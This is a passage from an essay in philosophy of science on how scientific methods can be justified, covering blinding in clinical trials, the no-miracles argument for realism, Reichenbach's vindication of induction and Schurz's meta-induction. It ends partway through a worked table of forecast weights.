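Some trials have had the same patients assessed both by people who knew which treatment each patient had received and by people who did not. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, published in 1994, the neurologists who knew found that one of the treatments seemed to help, but those who did not know found no benefit.

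In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials of this kind, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as an assessment of how well a patient could function. For each trial, the researchers worked out the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the odds without it. They then compared the two sets of assessors:

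ratio = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

A ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessors. The average ratio was 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, unblinded assessors would typically have found a reduction of about 49 percent. The two groups agreed about most patients, but disagreements over a few were enough to produce this difference.

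Hróbjartsson and colleagues called the difference between blinded and unblinded assessments observer bias. But nobody had an independent measure of how well the patients really were. The figures show only that the two groups of assessors disagreed. Concluding that the blinded assessors were right requires a further assumption, because an unblinded doctor might have known her patients better, or known which subtle changes to look for.

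The assumption is still reasonable, and people can test it where they do have a key. Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) showed veterinary students the same recordings of farm animals twice, slightly altered so that the students would not recognise them, with different information about the animals each time. The students' scores changed in the direction the information had led them to expect. Since the animals' behaviour was the same, the change must have been an error. To apply this result to neurologists, we have to assume that they are like the students in this respect.

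Blinding patients raises another difficulty. In 2014 Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, in which some patients knew whether they were getting the real treatment and others did not. Ten of the trials were of acupuncture. On average, the reported benefit of treatment was 0.56 standard deviations larger among patients who knew. If some patients said they felt better out of politeness, this was bias. But if a patient has less pain because she expects less, her report is correct, and it is misleading only if we want to know what the needles contribute by themselves. So whether the difference is an error depends partly on the question the trial was supposed to answer.

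### When two tests of the same rule disagree

The largest study of blinding, MetaBLIND, found no effect. A team including Hróbjartsson published it in 2020 as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each combining trials of the same treatment, so the team could compare blinded and unblinded trials within each meta-analysis. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, the average ratio between trials with unblinded and blinded assessors was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. For outcomes reported by patients, the ratio between trials with unblinded and blinded patients was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

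The team suggested that blinding may matter less than researchers think, or that the study may have missed blinding's effect. Researchers had not chosen at random which trials to blind, so blinded trials may differ from unblinded ones in other ways, such as their size or the patients they recruit. The team recommended repeating the study and continuing to blind trials in the meantime.

They had a good reason to doubt the rule's biggest test, though a critic might compare them to the rainmakers for keeping the rule after it failed. In the 2012 review, both groups of assessors had judged the same patients, so differences between trials could not explain the result. Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies of how trial design affects results, and analysed comparisons within trials separately from comparisons between them. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate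 treatment effects when outcomes are subjective.

The comparisons within trials have a weakness too, because few researchers use two sets of assessors, and those who do may already suspect a problem. To decide how much weight to give each kind of study, researchers rely on another rule of method, comparing like with like. That rule has its own support. For example, prayers in Murcia seemed to bring rain until someone compared dry spells of the same length.

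### One rule at a time

Sarbin used an equation to predict grades, but he could check the predictions without one. He needed accurate university records and a group of students whose data had not gone into fitting the equation. The students who watched the animal videos provided evidence for blinding, and the researchers used statistics to analyse their scores. Statisticians can test their methods on simulated data, where they know the right answer because they chose it. Like Neurath's sailors, who replace one plank while standing on the rest, people can test each of these rules while relying on others.

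People cannot test all the rules together, because they would have to collect results, compare them and draw a conclusion without following any rule. Many separate tests do not add up to one test of everything either, because two rules that people have only checked against each other could both be wrong, like the friends Ingrid and Desmond. Independent answer keys, such as grades and recordings of animals, make this less likely because they do not change to suit the person testing a rule.

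However, each of these tests uses Laudan's starting rule. A dean who distrusts equations can look up how well they predicted last year's grades, and she may change her mind about how to select next year's students, but only if she already thinks last year's results are a guide to next year's.

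## Whether usefulness shows that scientific theories are true

The dean would have a better reason to expect the equation to keep working if she knew why it had worked. Many philosophers think they have such an explanation for science as a whole, which is that its methods succeed because the theories that guide them are roughly true. This view, called scientific realism, extends to claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons.

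Realists need a further argument to get from good methods to true theories, because a theory that passes every test may be true or may only be good at predicting what people observe. Sankey (2006), in *Why Is It Rational to Believe Scientific Theories Are True?*, calls this the problem of method and truth.

### The no-miracles argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for inferring truth from usefulness in 1975. He wrote that every philosophy except realism turns the success of science into "a miracle". Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, mention quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. If nothing like an electron existed, this accuracy would be an astonishing coincidence.

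Ghins, in *Justifying scientific beliefs*, sets out Putnam's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever available hypothesis explains the facts best:

1. The theory makes accurate predictions.
2. The hypothesis that the theory is at least partly true explains why.
3. No other available hypothesis explains this as well.

*Conclusion.* The theory is at least partly true.

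Even Karl Popper, who denied that scientists need induction, accepted something similar. Sankey quotes his remark that Einstein's theory could hardly have predicted such precise measurements unless there was some truth in it. Popper admitted there might be a "whiff of inductivism" in this.

Richard Boyd, whom Putnam credited with the argument, applied it to scientific methods. Scientists rely on existing theories to build instruments and to decide which possibilities to test. Suppose researchers think an antibiotic kills bacteria by breaking down their cell walls. They use existing biological theories to identify a few serious alternatives, such as that the drug stops the bacteria from copying their DNA, and they test those while ignoring countless others. If those theories were badly wrong, the researchers would often ignore the correct explanation, and their methods would work much less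 well. Boyd concluded that the existing theories must be approximately true.

Harmonic analysis only partly fits this account, because the tide forecaster takes only the speeds of his waves from astronomy. Those speeds depend only on how the sun and moon move as seen from Earth, so someone who thought the sun went round the Earth could have supplied them too.

### Using explanation to defend explanation

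The philosopher Arthur Fine objected in the 1980s that this argument is circular. Scientists believe in electrons because electrons best explain what they observe. Anti-realists doubt that an explanation is true just because it is the best one. Putnam and Boyd answer that realism is the best explanation of the success of science, but this answer relies on the same kind of inference that anti-realists doubt.

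Stathis Psillos replied that the argument is only rule-circular, since it uses inference to the best explanation without including the reliability of such inference as a premise. He also took the reliabilist view that a reliable rule can justify a conclusion before anyone has shown that the rule is reliable. His reply works only if this view of justification is correct and inference to the best explanation tends to lead to the truth, including about unobservable things. Anti-realists reject the claim about unobservable things, so the reply gives them no new reason to become realists.

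As with counter-induction, a bad rule could be defended in the same way. If someone always accepts the worst explanation she can think of, and nearly all her theories fail, she would conclude that her rule is excellent at finding the truth, because that is the worst explanation of her failures.

Inference to the best explanation may have a good record in everyday life. Ghins discusses an example from Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, in which someone finds grey hairs on the floor, hears small noises, notices that cheese has disappeared and concludes that she has a mouse. Ghins argues that this is convincing because people have seen mice eat cheese and shed hair, not because it is a satisfying explanation. Ptolemy's crystalline spheres were a satisfying explanation of why the planets keep to their paths, but the spheres do not exist.

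If Ghins is right, the mouse example does little to support Putnam. People have often seen mice and their traces together, so they know that the traces are a sign of a mouse. But nobody has been able to check whether theories are true separately from whether they succeed, to find out how often the two go together.

### Successful theories that were false

The history of science does provide something like a check, because scientists now reject many theories that once did well. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, counted a theory as successful if it had explained a variety of things and led to correct predictions. His list of successful theories now considered false includes:

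- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy
- the phlogiston theory, in which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston
- the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid
- the theory that light is a wave in an invisible ether

Larry Laudan thought that for every successful past theory whose main entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose main entities we no longer believe in. He also pointed out that the theory that continents move, which is now accepted, was unsuccessful for about thirty years, while geologists who rejected it did good work from about 1920 to 1960.

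Some realists answer by limiting their claim to mature sciences, or to theories that predicted something new. This excludes some of Laudan's examples, but not the ether. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory that light is a wave in the ether. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. He thought this absurd, but another judge tried the experiment and saw the spot. Physicists still accept much of Fresnel's mathematics, but they no longer believe in the ether.

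The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* examines whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. Many realists now defend only the parts responsible for a theory's success, such as Fresnel's equations. This seems right about Fresnel, but those parts are easier to identify after a later theory has replaced the rest. Physicists of Fresnel's time thought a wave had to be a wave in something, so they would probably have counted the ether among the parts responsible for his theory's success.

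### Why the theories we have are successful

Both sides accept that science predicts well. Ak (2024) points out in *Reconsidering Scientific Realism* that they disagree about whether this success needs an explanation and, if so, which one. Van Fraassen suggested in 1980 that selection explains it. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones they still hold are bound to have succeeded, whether or not they are true.

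If 1,000 people forecast the tide each day by tossing a coin, and the port dismisses anyone who makes a mistake, about one forecaster will be left after ten days. Chance and the dismissals are enough to explain her perfect record, so we don't need to suppose that she understands the sea.

But on the eleventh day she will be right only half the time. If theories had survived by luck alone, they would start to fail as soon as people used them for something new, and many don't. So selection explains our theories' good records but not their continued success. Van Fraassen could add that a surviving theory may be right about everything people can observe. Realists find this explanation shallow, like saying that a clock has been right all week because it is an accurate clock, but it does explain the continued success without relying on any claim about electrons.

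### When a successful theory is probably false

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that Putnam's argument commits the base-rate fallacy. Even if true theories usually succeed and false ones seldom do, most successful theories could still be false if the base rate, the proportion of all theories that are true, is low enough.

Suppose 1 theory in 1,000 is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 1 percent of the time. Out of 100,000 theories, all 100 true ones will succeed, and so will 999 of the 99,900 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the successful theories are therefore true. With T for "true" and S for "successful", the calculation is

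P(T | S) = P(S | T)P(T) / [P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | not T)P(not T)]

= 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

In *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Dyck (2023) uses these figures to argue against Psillos, who suggested that we can trust scientists' judgement without knowing the base rate because scientists are cautious about calling a theory true. Even if they mistake only 1 percent of false theories for true ones, most of the theories they approve could be false.

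Success is still evidence of truth in this example, since it raises the probability that a theory is true from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. If only 1 false theory in 10,000 succeeded, success would raise that probability to 91 percent. A realist who talks about miracles may mean that false theories succeed about that rarely, but a critic can reply that true theories are even rarer.

Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can settle whether success shows that theories are true. They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Doctors can find out which positive results were wrong by waiting to see who develops symptoms, but there is no similar way to find out later which successful theories are true. Realists would not need the no-miracles argument if they had another way to find out how many theories are true, and if they assume that many are, they assume what anti-realists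 deny.

*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. The proportion of true theories may well be higher among these. But scientists chose them partly because they had succeeded, so a realist cannot count that success again as independent evidence that they are true.

Laudan's list of successful but false theories does not settle the matter either, because success can be a good test of truth even when most successful theories are false. In the example, every true theory succeeds and 99 percent of false ones fail, yet ten out of eleven successful theories are false. Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular things instead. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of evidence such as Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments on particles jiggling in liquid, not because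 most successful theories are true.

### Counting the failures too

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied to Howson in 2018. As Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains, they start from how often theories in a field succeed when scientists test them, instead of from one theory already known to be successful. Let R be this rate, and let k be the highest rate at which false theories succeed. Since true theories can't succeed more than 100 percent of the time, R can be no greater than P(T) + k. Therefore

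P(T) ≥ R − k

In the earlier example, about 1.1 percent of theories succeeded, hardly more than the 1 percent that would have succeeded if all of them had been false. If 5 percent succeeded instead, false theories could account for at most one of those five percentage points, so at least 4 percent of theories would have to be true. If true theories always succeed, about four out of five successful theories would be true, even though 95 percent of all theories failed.

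This is a good answer to Howson because it uses evidence about the base rate instead of assuming one, but that evidence is hard to collect. Magnus and Callender think nobody can count all the theories scientists have considered. Dyck adds that scientists drop the worst ideas before testing them, so the false theories they test may succeed fairly often. If false theories succeed 3 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, only about two in five successful theories in the example are true.

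Another critic, Florian Boge, asked why the success of earlier theories should be evidence about a new one. Someone who knew of several fairly good weather forecasters in ancient Greece might not trust a new forecaster just because she also talked about the weather. Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about her, the others' record is a reasonable guide, and that we can revise our estimate if she does badly. That is a normal way to learn from experience, but it uses the projection premise, so using the no-miracles argument to support that premise would be circular.

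Nyström also accepts that Dawid and Hartmann have not shown that false theories rarely succeed. Laudan's list is more relevant to this question. If a field contains several successful theories that contradict one another, at most one can be true, so false theories must succeed fairly often in that field.

### Accurate predictions and useful ones

A theory can predict accurately without being true, and people can also do well by acting on an inaccurate prediction. *Pragmatic Justification*, which described people who treat every rainy day as the first of two, adds that the gains from using a rule need not rise and fall with how often the rule is right.

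Suppose a farmer has hay lying in a field after a rainy day, and that it rains again the next day after one rainy day in five. Covering the hay costs £10, and uncovered hay loses £100 in value if it rains.

| The farmer's rule | How often it is right | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a dry day and leave the hay | 80% | £100 | £0 | £20 |
| Expect rain and cover the hay | 20% | £10 | £10 | £10 |

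The farmer who expects rain is usually wrong, but she loses half as much money. If we judged the two rules by profit, we would choose the less accurate one.

She could do just as well without any false beliefs. If she knew that the chance of rain was 20 percent, she could work out that covering the hay was worth £10. She could also change her mind if covers became more expensive, while someone who simply expected rain would go on covering the hay. Accurate beliefs are still useful, but we should judge a method's accuracy by counting its correct predictions, not the money people made by following them.

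### Whether the argument from usefulness needs truth

For the argument from usefulness to work, the harbour master must be right about what the forecasters said and how high the water came, but she doesn't need a true theory of what moves the water. Likewise, navigators still find their position by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth.

Realists might say that a theory's truth would at least give us a reason to expect it to keep working. If a theory is true of next year's tides as well as last year's, it will predict next year's correctly. But all the evidence for it comes from past tides. A rival theory that agreed with it until tonight and differed from it afterwards would have the same record. Magnus and Callender think most realists set this problem aside and do not expect the no-miracles argument to solve it.

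Truth may matter more when conditions change. If the port builds a breakwater, the harmonic forecaster will need new measurements, while an engineer who understands how water moves may be able to predict the effect before it is built. This is a good reason to look for theories that are right about causes. But the harbour master can judge the engineer by how well he predicted the effects of other breakwaters, without deciding whether the engineer's theory is true of things nobody can observe.

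The argument from usefulness therefore needs only continued practical success. A realist and a follower of van Fraassen could both hire the harmonic forecaster based on his log, even though they disagree about whether to believe in electrons. Both would still need a reason to think he will forecast as well next year.

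## Defending a method as the only one that could work

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepted that nobody can give such a reason, but he thought people could justify using induction without one. He argued that Hume demanded too much by assuming that we can justify an inductive inference only by showing that its conclusion is true. Showing that would be enough, but we can also justify an inference as we would a bet, by showing that it is the best one open to us, even if we have no idea whether we will win. He thought people make such bets whenever they expect the sun to rise or their next meal to nourish them.

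### Validation and vindication

The philosopher Herbert Feigl, who worked on the problem at the same time, had a similar idea. In *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* (1934), he called the principle a "pragmatic or operational maxim", which makes it more like advice than a claim about the world. His later essay *De principiis non disputandum…?* begins with the observation that people who are challenged tend to appeal to more and more general principles until they reach some that they consider indisputable, and they may still disagree about those.

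Feigl therefore distinguished two kinds of justification, which *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (Salmon 1957) explains. We *validate* an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and we validate a rule by deriving it from other accepted rules. We *vindicate* a rule by showing that adopting it is a good way to reach some goal. The harbour master can validate tomorrow's forecast by the rules of harmonic analysis, and her trust in harmonic analysis by induction from her log. She has no further rule to validate induction itself, but she can still ask whether adopting it serves her goal of predicting the tides.

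P. F. Strawson thought induction needed no further justification, because being reasonable simply means using induction to fit our beliefs to the evidence. Salmon replied that "reasonable" can mean either following the accepted rules or choosing good ways to reach our goals, and that Hume's argument raises doubt about whether following the rules is a good way to reach our goals. If induction is reasonable only by definition, Salmon wrote, then by using it "you can call yourself 'reasonable'", but this doesn't show that induction helps us reach our goals.

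A vindication always depends on a goal. Huber holds that we cannot meaningfully ask whether a system of logic is justified until we have said what we want from it. Reichenbach's argument therefore applies only to people who want to make predictions, but that includes nearly everyone, and certainly the priest.

### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach imagined a blind man who is lost in the mountains and feels a path with his stick. He doesn't know where the path goes, and it may lead him over a cliff. He follows it anyway, because if he can get out at all, it will be by following the path.

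To show that induction is like the path, we can compare it with another method in two kinds of world. Salmon, in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, uses crystal gazing as the rival:

| | Nature is uniform enough | Nature is not uniform enough |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Succeeds | Fails |
| Crystal gazing | May succeed or fail | Fails |

If a crystal gazer's predictions kept coming true in a world that otherwise seemed too chaotic for induction, her success would itself be a regularity. People who use induction could notice it and start following her advice, so induction would work in that world too. Reichenbach concluded that if any method works, induction does, and that we have nothing to lose by using it.

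This argument avoids Hume's circle because it is deductive and has no premise about how well induction has worked in the past. It does assume deduction, but Salmon thought this was fair because we can establish deductive logic before we know any facts about the world.

The table is too simple, as Salmon pointed out, because nature may be uniform in some ways and not in others. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, restates the argument with degrees of uniformity from 0 to 1 and a threshold above which induction does better than chance. But a method that does better than chance can still do worse than a rival, so the restated argument does not show that induction is the best choice in a partly orderly world.

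Reichenbach's own version is more exact. He took the goal of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency. Let hₙ be the proportion of the first n days on which the tide reached the mark. This proportion has the limit p if, for any margin ε, however small, there is some day after which it is always true that

|hₙ − p| < ε

He recommended using the proportion observed so far as our estimate of the limit, and revising the estimate as new days come in. Philosophers often call this the straight rule. If there is a limit, its definition guarantees that anyone who follows the rule will eventually get as close to it as she likes and stay at least that close. Unlike Peirce's grain inspector, she doesn't need random samples, because the limit concerns the days in the order they come.

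Suppose the tide reached the mark on 90 of the first 100 days, and that the proportion will stay close to 90 percent forever. Four rules give these estimates:

| Rule | Estimate after 100 days | Estimate in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 90% | 90% |
| Ignore the record and treat both outcomes as equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Counter-induction | 10% | 10% |
| Counter-induction for a million days, then the straight rule | 10% | 90% |

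Unlike Max Black's inductive defence of induction, the argument gives us a reason to reject counter-induction. Black objected that a counter-inductivist also revises his estimates in light of evidence. Salmon answered that these revisions never bring the counter-inductivist to the right figure unless the limit is one half. The fourth rule is a bigger problem for the argument.

### An oracle that beats induction

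Suppose the tide reaches the mark on half of all days, in no pattern anyone can find, and the oracle predicts every day correctly. The straight rule leads the harbour master to the correct figure, 50 percent, but that is useless to a captain who wants to know whether the tide will reach the mark tomorrow. Black complained that Reichenbach had narrowed the goal of prediction to suit his argument, since people can want to know the future without caring about limits of frequencies. Salmon replied that Reichenbach had argued at length that every problem of prediction comes down to finding such limits.

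Reichenbach's answer to the example is that the oracle's hits and misses also form a series, in which the proportion of hits has a limit of 100 percent. The harbour master can count them and then follow the oracle. This is a good answer if she can see the forecasts and check them. But induction has then succeeded by choosing a forecaster rather than by predicting the tides, and she will have missed some good forecasts before she started following the oracle. Gerhard Schurz has since developed a mathematical defence of induction based on choosing among forecasters in this way.

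Black also suggested that people could just as well use clairvoyance to judge induction. In *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, a crystal gazer does this and predicts that science will have a run of bad luck. Salmon thought a vindication would break this symmetry. If we can vindicate induction but not clairvoyance, it is pointless to test induction by clairvoyance. The harbour master could say this to the priest who proposes asking the oracle whom to hire, but only if the vindication works.

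### Too many rules

The forecaster who follows the fourth rule plans to use counter-induction for a million days, or about 2,700 years, and then switch. He has the same long-run guarantee as the harbour master, although for the rest of their lives he will disagree with her about the chance of high water.

Reichenbach knew that there were infinitely many such rules. Each adds a correction to the observed proportion, and gives the estimate

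hₙ + cₙ

where cₙ can be anything at first but must shrink to zero as n grows. For any estimate someone might want to make tomorrow, some rule of this form recommends it.

He preferred a correction of zero because he thought it carried the smallest risk, since any other correction might delay success. But he admitted that another correction might also bring success sooner, and if we know nothing about the future, we cannot say which is more likely. He added that the choice did not matter much because all the rules reach the same value in the end, but that does not help someone who has to act before they do.

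The straight rule has a related weakness. A hundred days of high water are compatible with any limit, because the first hundred days of an endless series don't affect its limit. The harbour master could therefore follow the right rule and still be wrong throughout her career. Shaffer quotes the philosopher Laurence BonJour's objection that Reichenbach gives us no reason to think inductive conclusions are even likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed. He called such estimates "blind posits", meaning bets whose odds we don't know, and said that philosophers know the common belief in their success "is not justifiable".

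Bertrand Russell raised a different difficulty in 1948. Suppose the tide has reached the mark on each of the last hundred days. All hundred tides belong to the class of tides that reach the mark, but also to the class of tides that reach it on a day other than tomorrow. If the harbour master expects tomorrow's tide to belong to the second class too, she will be wrong. Russell concluded that induction is safe only for certain kinds of class, and that we need principles not drawn from experience to identify them. Reichenbach could reply that one failure does not affect the long run, but the harbour master still has to decide which classes to count.

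Salmon considered this the most promising approach to Hume's problem, but thought the argument justified too many rules. Decades later, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, he acknowledged that most other philosophers had not found it persuasive. In *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, Pitts (2023) calls the short run the argument's notorious weakness. The argument gives anyone who wants to make predictions a reason to avoid rules that are certain to fail in the long run, but no guidance about what to expect tomorrow.

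### Methods we cannot do without

Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, borrow Reichenbach's idea for a more ambitious purpose. He thought it justified only a bet, whereas they want to explain why people are justified in believing what their most basic methods tell them. A method is basic for someone if it supports her other methods and none of them supports it. On their account, she is justified in using such a method, unless something else counts against it, if there is a project she rationally ought to pursue and two conditions hold:

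1. She can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. She cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

Here, "ineffective" means that she could not succeed by using the method. So the second condition allows other methods to work too, as long as this one works if any does. "Can" has its everyday sense. We can imagine a world in which an eagle rescues the blind man if he jumps up and down three times, but this doesn't give him an alternative to the path.

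Enoch and Schechter apply this argument to inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning that realists use to defend belief in electrons. People try to make sense of what happens around them, and Enoch and Schechter think that someone who never tried would not be fully rational. They argue that we can succeed by looking for the best explanation, and that if this did not work, nothing similar would. They conclude that we are justified in reasoning this way before we have any evidence that it is reliable.

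Other projects support other methods. Someone who plans to stay in port if the tide is low needs modus ponens, because she must be able to conclude, when the tide is low, that she should stay in port. No project seems to need Haack's modus morons, so the account distinguishes two rules that circular arguments support equally well.

Enoch and Schechter consider the objection that their account has the same problem as Reichenbach's, because there are many rules for choosing explanations. They reply that they don't need to single out one rule. They say people may also be justified in using a rule that differs only slightly from ours, while nobody could succeed with one as strange as always accepting the third-worst explanation. They doubt that any rule is both strange enough to be unacceptable and good enough to succeed. But someone could follow the rule of accepting the best explanation until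 2200 and the third-worst after that. She would explain things well all her life, and her rule still seems unacceptable. Enoch and Schechter might answer that nobody reasons that way.

Enoch and Schechter also imagine a community whose members have always used counter-induction and could not predict anything without it. They argue that these people are just unlucky and, though they may seem justified, fail the first condition because they cannot succeed by using counter-induction. This seems right, but our reason for thinking that counter-induction will keep failing is that it has failed so far, and a counter-inductivist would take that as a good sign. Like reliabilism, the account explains why one side is justified and the other is not, but only people who already reason as we do can use it to find out which side they are on.

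The account shares another difficulty with reliabilism. Suppose a demon deceives someone whose experiences are exactly like yours, so that her explanations are always wrong. Most people would say she reasons as responsibly as you do. Enoch and Schechter reply that she may still be justified if she could have succeeded in circumstances similar enough to her own. But they admit that their account seems to imply that you are justified and she is not. They accept this because they think every plausible theory has some consequence like this.

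### Why needing a method should be a reason to believe

The most serious worry is that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. If someone offers you a lot of money to believe that the tide will be high, the offer gives you a reason to want the belief but no evidence about the tide.

Enoch and Schechter reply that their account covers only basic methods, and only projects that people rationally ought to pursue. Someone who adopts a method because of a bribe or a threat has reasoned her way to it, so it is not basic for her. They also consider someone who already uses a bad method when a villain threatens to ruin her understanding of the world unless she keeps using it. She still explains things by other means, and the bad method only keeps the villain from interfering.

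These replies deal with bribes and threats, but not with the blind man. Enoch and Schechter agree that he is justified in following the path but not in believing that it will save him. They say his case is different because survival is not rationally required, and because he can survive without believing that he will. But a scientist may not need belief either, since she could treat the best explanation as a bet, as Reichenbach did with predictions, and keep testing it. Enoch and Schechter point out that nobody counts as a successful explainer if her beliefs are all wrong. Success therefore requires true beliefs, but that doesn't show that we will succeed.

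Their account is more convincing about blame. They say the justification they mean is closely tied to responsible thinking, and we can hardly call people irresponsible for using the only sort of method that could work. But a responsible thinker can still be wrong about nearly everything, so this is not evidence that explanations are true.

### Choosing methods for a world we have not seen

As Lynch and Silva pointed out, circular arguments give no reason to someone who rejects our most basic principles. Lynch adds in *Truth and Freedom* that the same difficulty can arise within one person, since someone who adopts a new basic principle may be unable to give a reason for it that she would have accepted before. People can hardly settle by vote which methods deserve trust, so Lynch looks for practical reasons that they can offer one another.

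He thinks usefulness is the right sort of reason to offer but isn't enough by itself, because few opponents of science reject all of it. A creationist will drive over bridges and take medicine, and claim only that scripture is a better guide to the age of the Earth, so pointing out that bridges stand up doesn't answer his claim.

Lynch therefore proposes a game, modelled on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it. The players decide which methods to favour, for example in schools and in awarding grants, on a planet called Parallel Earth. They know it will look like our Earth and that they will live there afterwards. They don't know what education or social position they will have, or which methods will be reliable.

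Since the players can't choose methods for their reliability, Lynch expects them to choose ones that anyone can use, repeat and check. If only priests could read the oracle, a player who might not become a priest would be unwise to choose it for making decisions about the harbour. Observation and experiment are open to everyone, so every player has a practical reason to favour them, whatever methods they trusted before the game.

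A committed opponent, such as a creationist, could refuse to play Lynch's game. The creationist thinks he knows that scripture is reliable, and that it would be reliable on any planet God made. Lynch asks him to set aside this belief, which is the one in dispute. A scientist has to set aside her trust in experiment too, so the rules apply equally to both, but the creationist may think it is wrong to ignore God's word even for a game.

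Even if he plays, he may not choose science. Anyone who can read can look up a verse of scripture as often as she likes, but very few people can repeat an experiment in particle physics. Lynch accepts that showing scientific methods have the openness he wants would take some work. Openness is also not enough to justify teaching a method, since tossing a coin is more open than either and nobody would want schools to teach it as a way of finding out the age of the Earth. Lynch could answer that open methods let people notice and correct mistakes, but that is an advantage only if checking tends to reveal mistakes, which the players are not allowed to assume.

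The game works better for people who already think they owe one another reasons. If a member of the port council accepts that everyone affected by a decision should be able to question it, he has a reason to prefer the harmonic forecaster, whose calculations other people can learn and check. He can accept this reason and still privately believe in the oracle, because the reason concerns how the council should decide and has no bearing on whether the tide will reach the mark.

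### What is left for past success to do

Reichenbach's argument would have been just as good before anyone had made a successful prediction. It would apply equally to a harbour master whose log had burned and to one whose log recorded a hundred failures in a row. It avoids circularity by not using the record at all, so the successes of science add nothing to it. When Dawkins said that planes fly and computers compute, he was giving evidence that science works, not a vindication. Reichenbach's argument also defends only induction, which the priest uses too, and not the experiments and statistics that the priest distrusts.

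Lynch's players also have to ignore the record, because they could learn from it which methods are reliable. Enoch and Schechter do not need the record at first, but they let people use it later. Someone who is justified in looking for the best explanation can use a version of the no-miracles argument to conclude that such reasoning is reliable. The argument is rule-circular, but they think it can still have value, because her justification for using the rule did not depend on already believing it reliable. An astrologer cannot defend astrology in the same way, because astrology is not needed for any project that reason requires.

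This gives the argument from usefulness a place, but only for people who accept the first step, which covers only very general methods. The harbour master does not depend on either forecaster in the way the blind man depends on his path, since both bring her a forecast every morning. She has to look at the log to find out which predicts better.

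## Following whichever method has the best record

The log would be useful without any assumption about next year if the harbour master could prove that following good records is a sensible policy whatever the tides do. Gerhard Schurz thinks mathematics supplies such a proof. He distinguishes object-induction, which people apply to events themselves, from meta-induction, which they apply to methods of prediction. Someone who expects high water because high water has been common is using object-induction. Someone who listens to the forecaster with the better record is using meta-induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, argues in two steps:

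1. Whatever the world is like, the right form of meta-induction does almost as well as the best method available.
2. So far, object-induction, which includes scientific prediction, has had a better record than its rivals.

*Conclusion.* We are justified in continuing to favour object-induction.

The first step is a theorem, and the second is a claim about the past. Neither assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the argument avoids Hume's circle. It also relies on past success, which Reichenbach's argument did not.

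### A game of predictions

Schurz adapted the theorem from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. The theorem applies to a prediction game. Every day several forecasters predict the tide, and the harbour master, who can see their forecasts and their records, makes her own forecast. Then the tide comes in and everyone gets a score. The tides may be regular, random or controlled by a demon who wants her to fail.

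Let the outcome be 1 if the tide reaches the mark and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast can be any number from 0 to 1, so 0.9 means that high water is very likely. A loss function measures how bad a forecast was. The simplest one is the distance between forecast and outcome:

loss = |forecast − outcome|

A forecast of 0.9 loses 0.1 if the tide reaches the mark and 0.9 if it does not. The day's score is 1 minus the loss, and a forecaster's success rate is the average of his scores. If he only ever says 0 or 1, his success rate is the proportion of days on which he was right. The theorem also covers other loss functions, such as the squared distance, if they are convex and stay between 0 and 1. Convexity means that the loss of the average of two forecasts is never larger than the average of their losses.

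The harbour master's own forecast is a weighted average of the others. If there are m methods and method i has a total score of Sᵢ after n days, its weight for the next day is

wᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ) / Σ exp(ηSⱼ), with η = √(8 ln(m)/(n + 1))

The sum runs over all the methods, so the weights add up to 1. Because the weights are exponential, a method that keeps falling further behind soon has almost no influence. The number η gets smaller as the record gets longer, so a lead of one point affects the weights less after a thousand days than after two.

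Suppose the three methods are the harmonic forecaster, the oracle and a clerk who says 0.5 every day. The table gives each forecast, with its weight in brackets.

| Day | Harmonic forecaster | Oracle | Clerk | Harbour master | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 0.5 (33%) | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 (38%) | 1 (46%) | 0.5 (16%) | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 (62%) | 0 (19%) | 0.5 (19%) | 0.66 | 1 |

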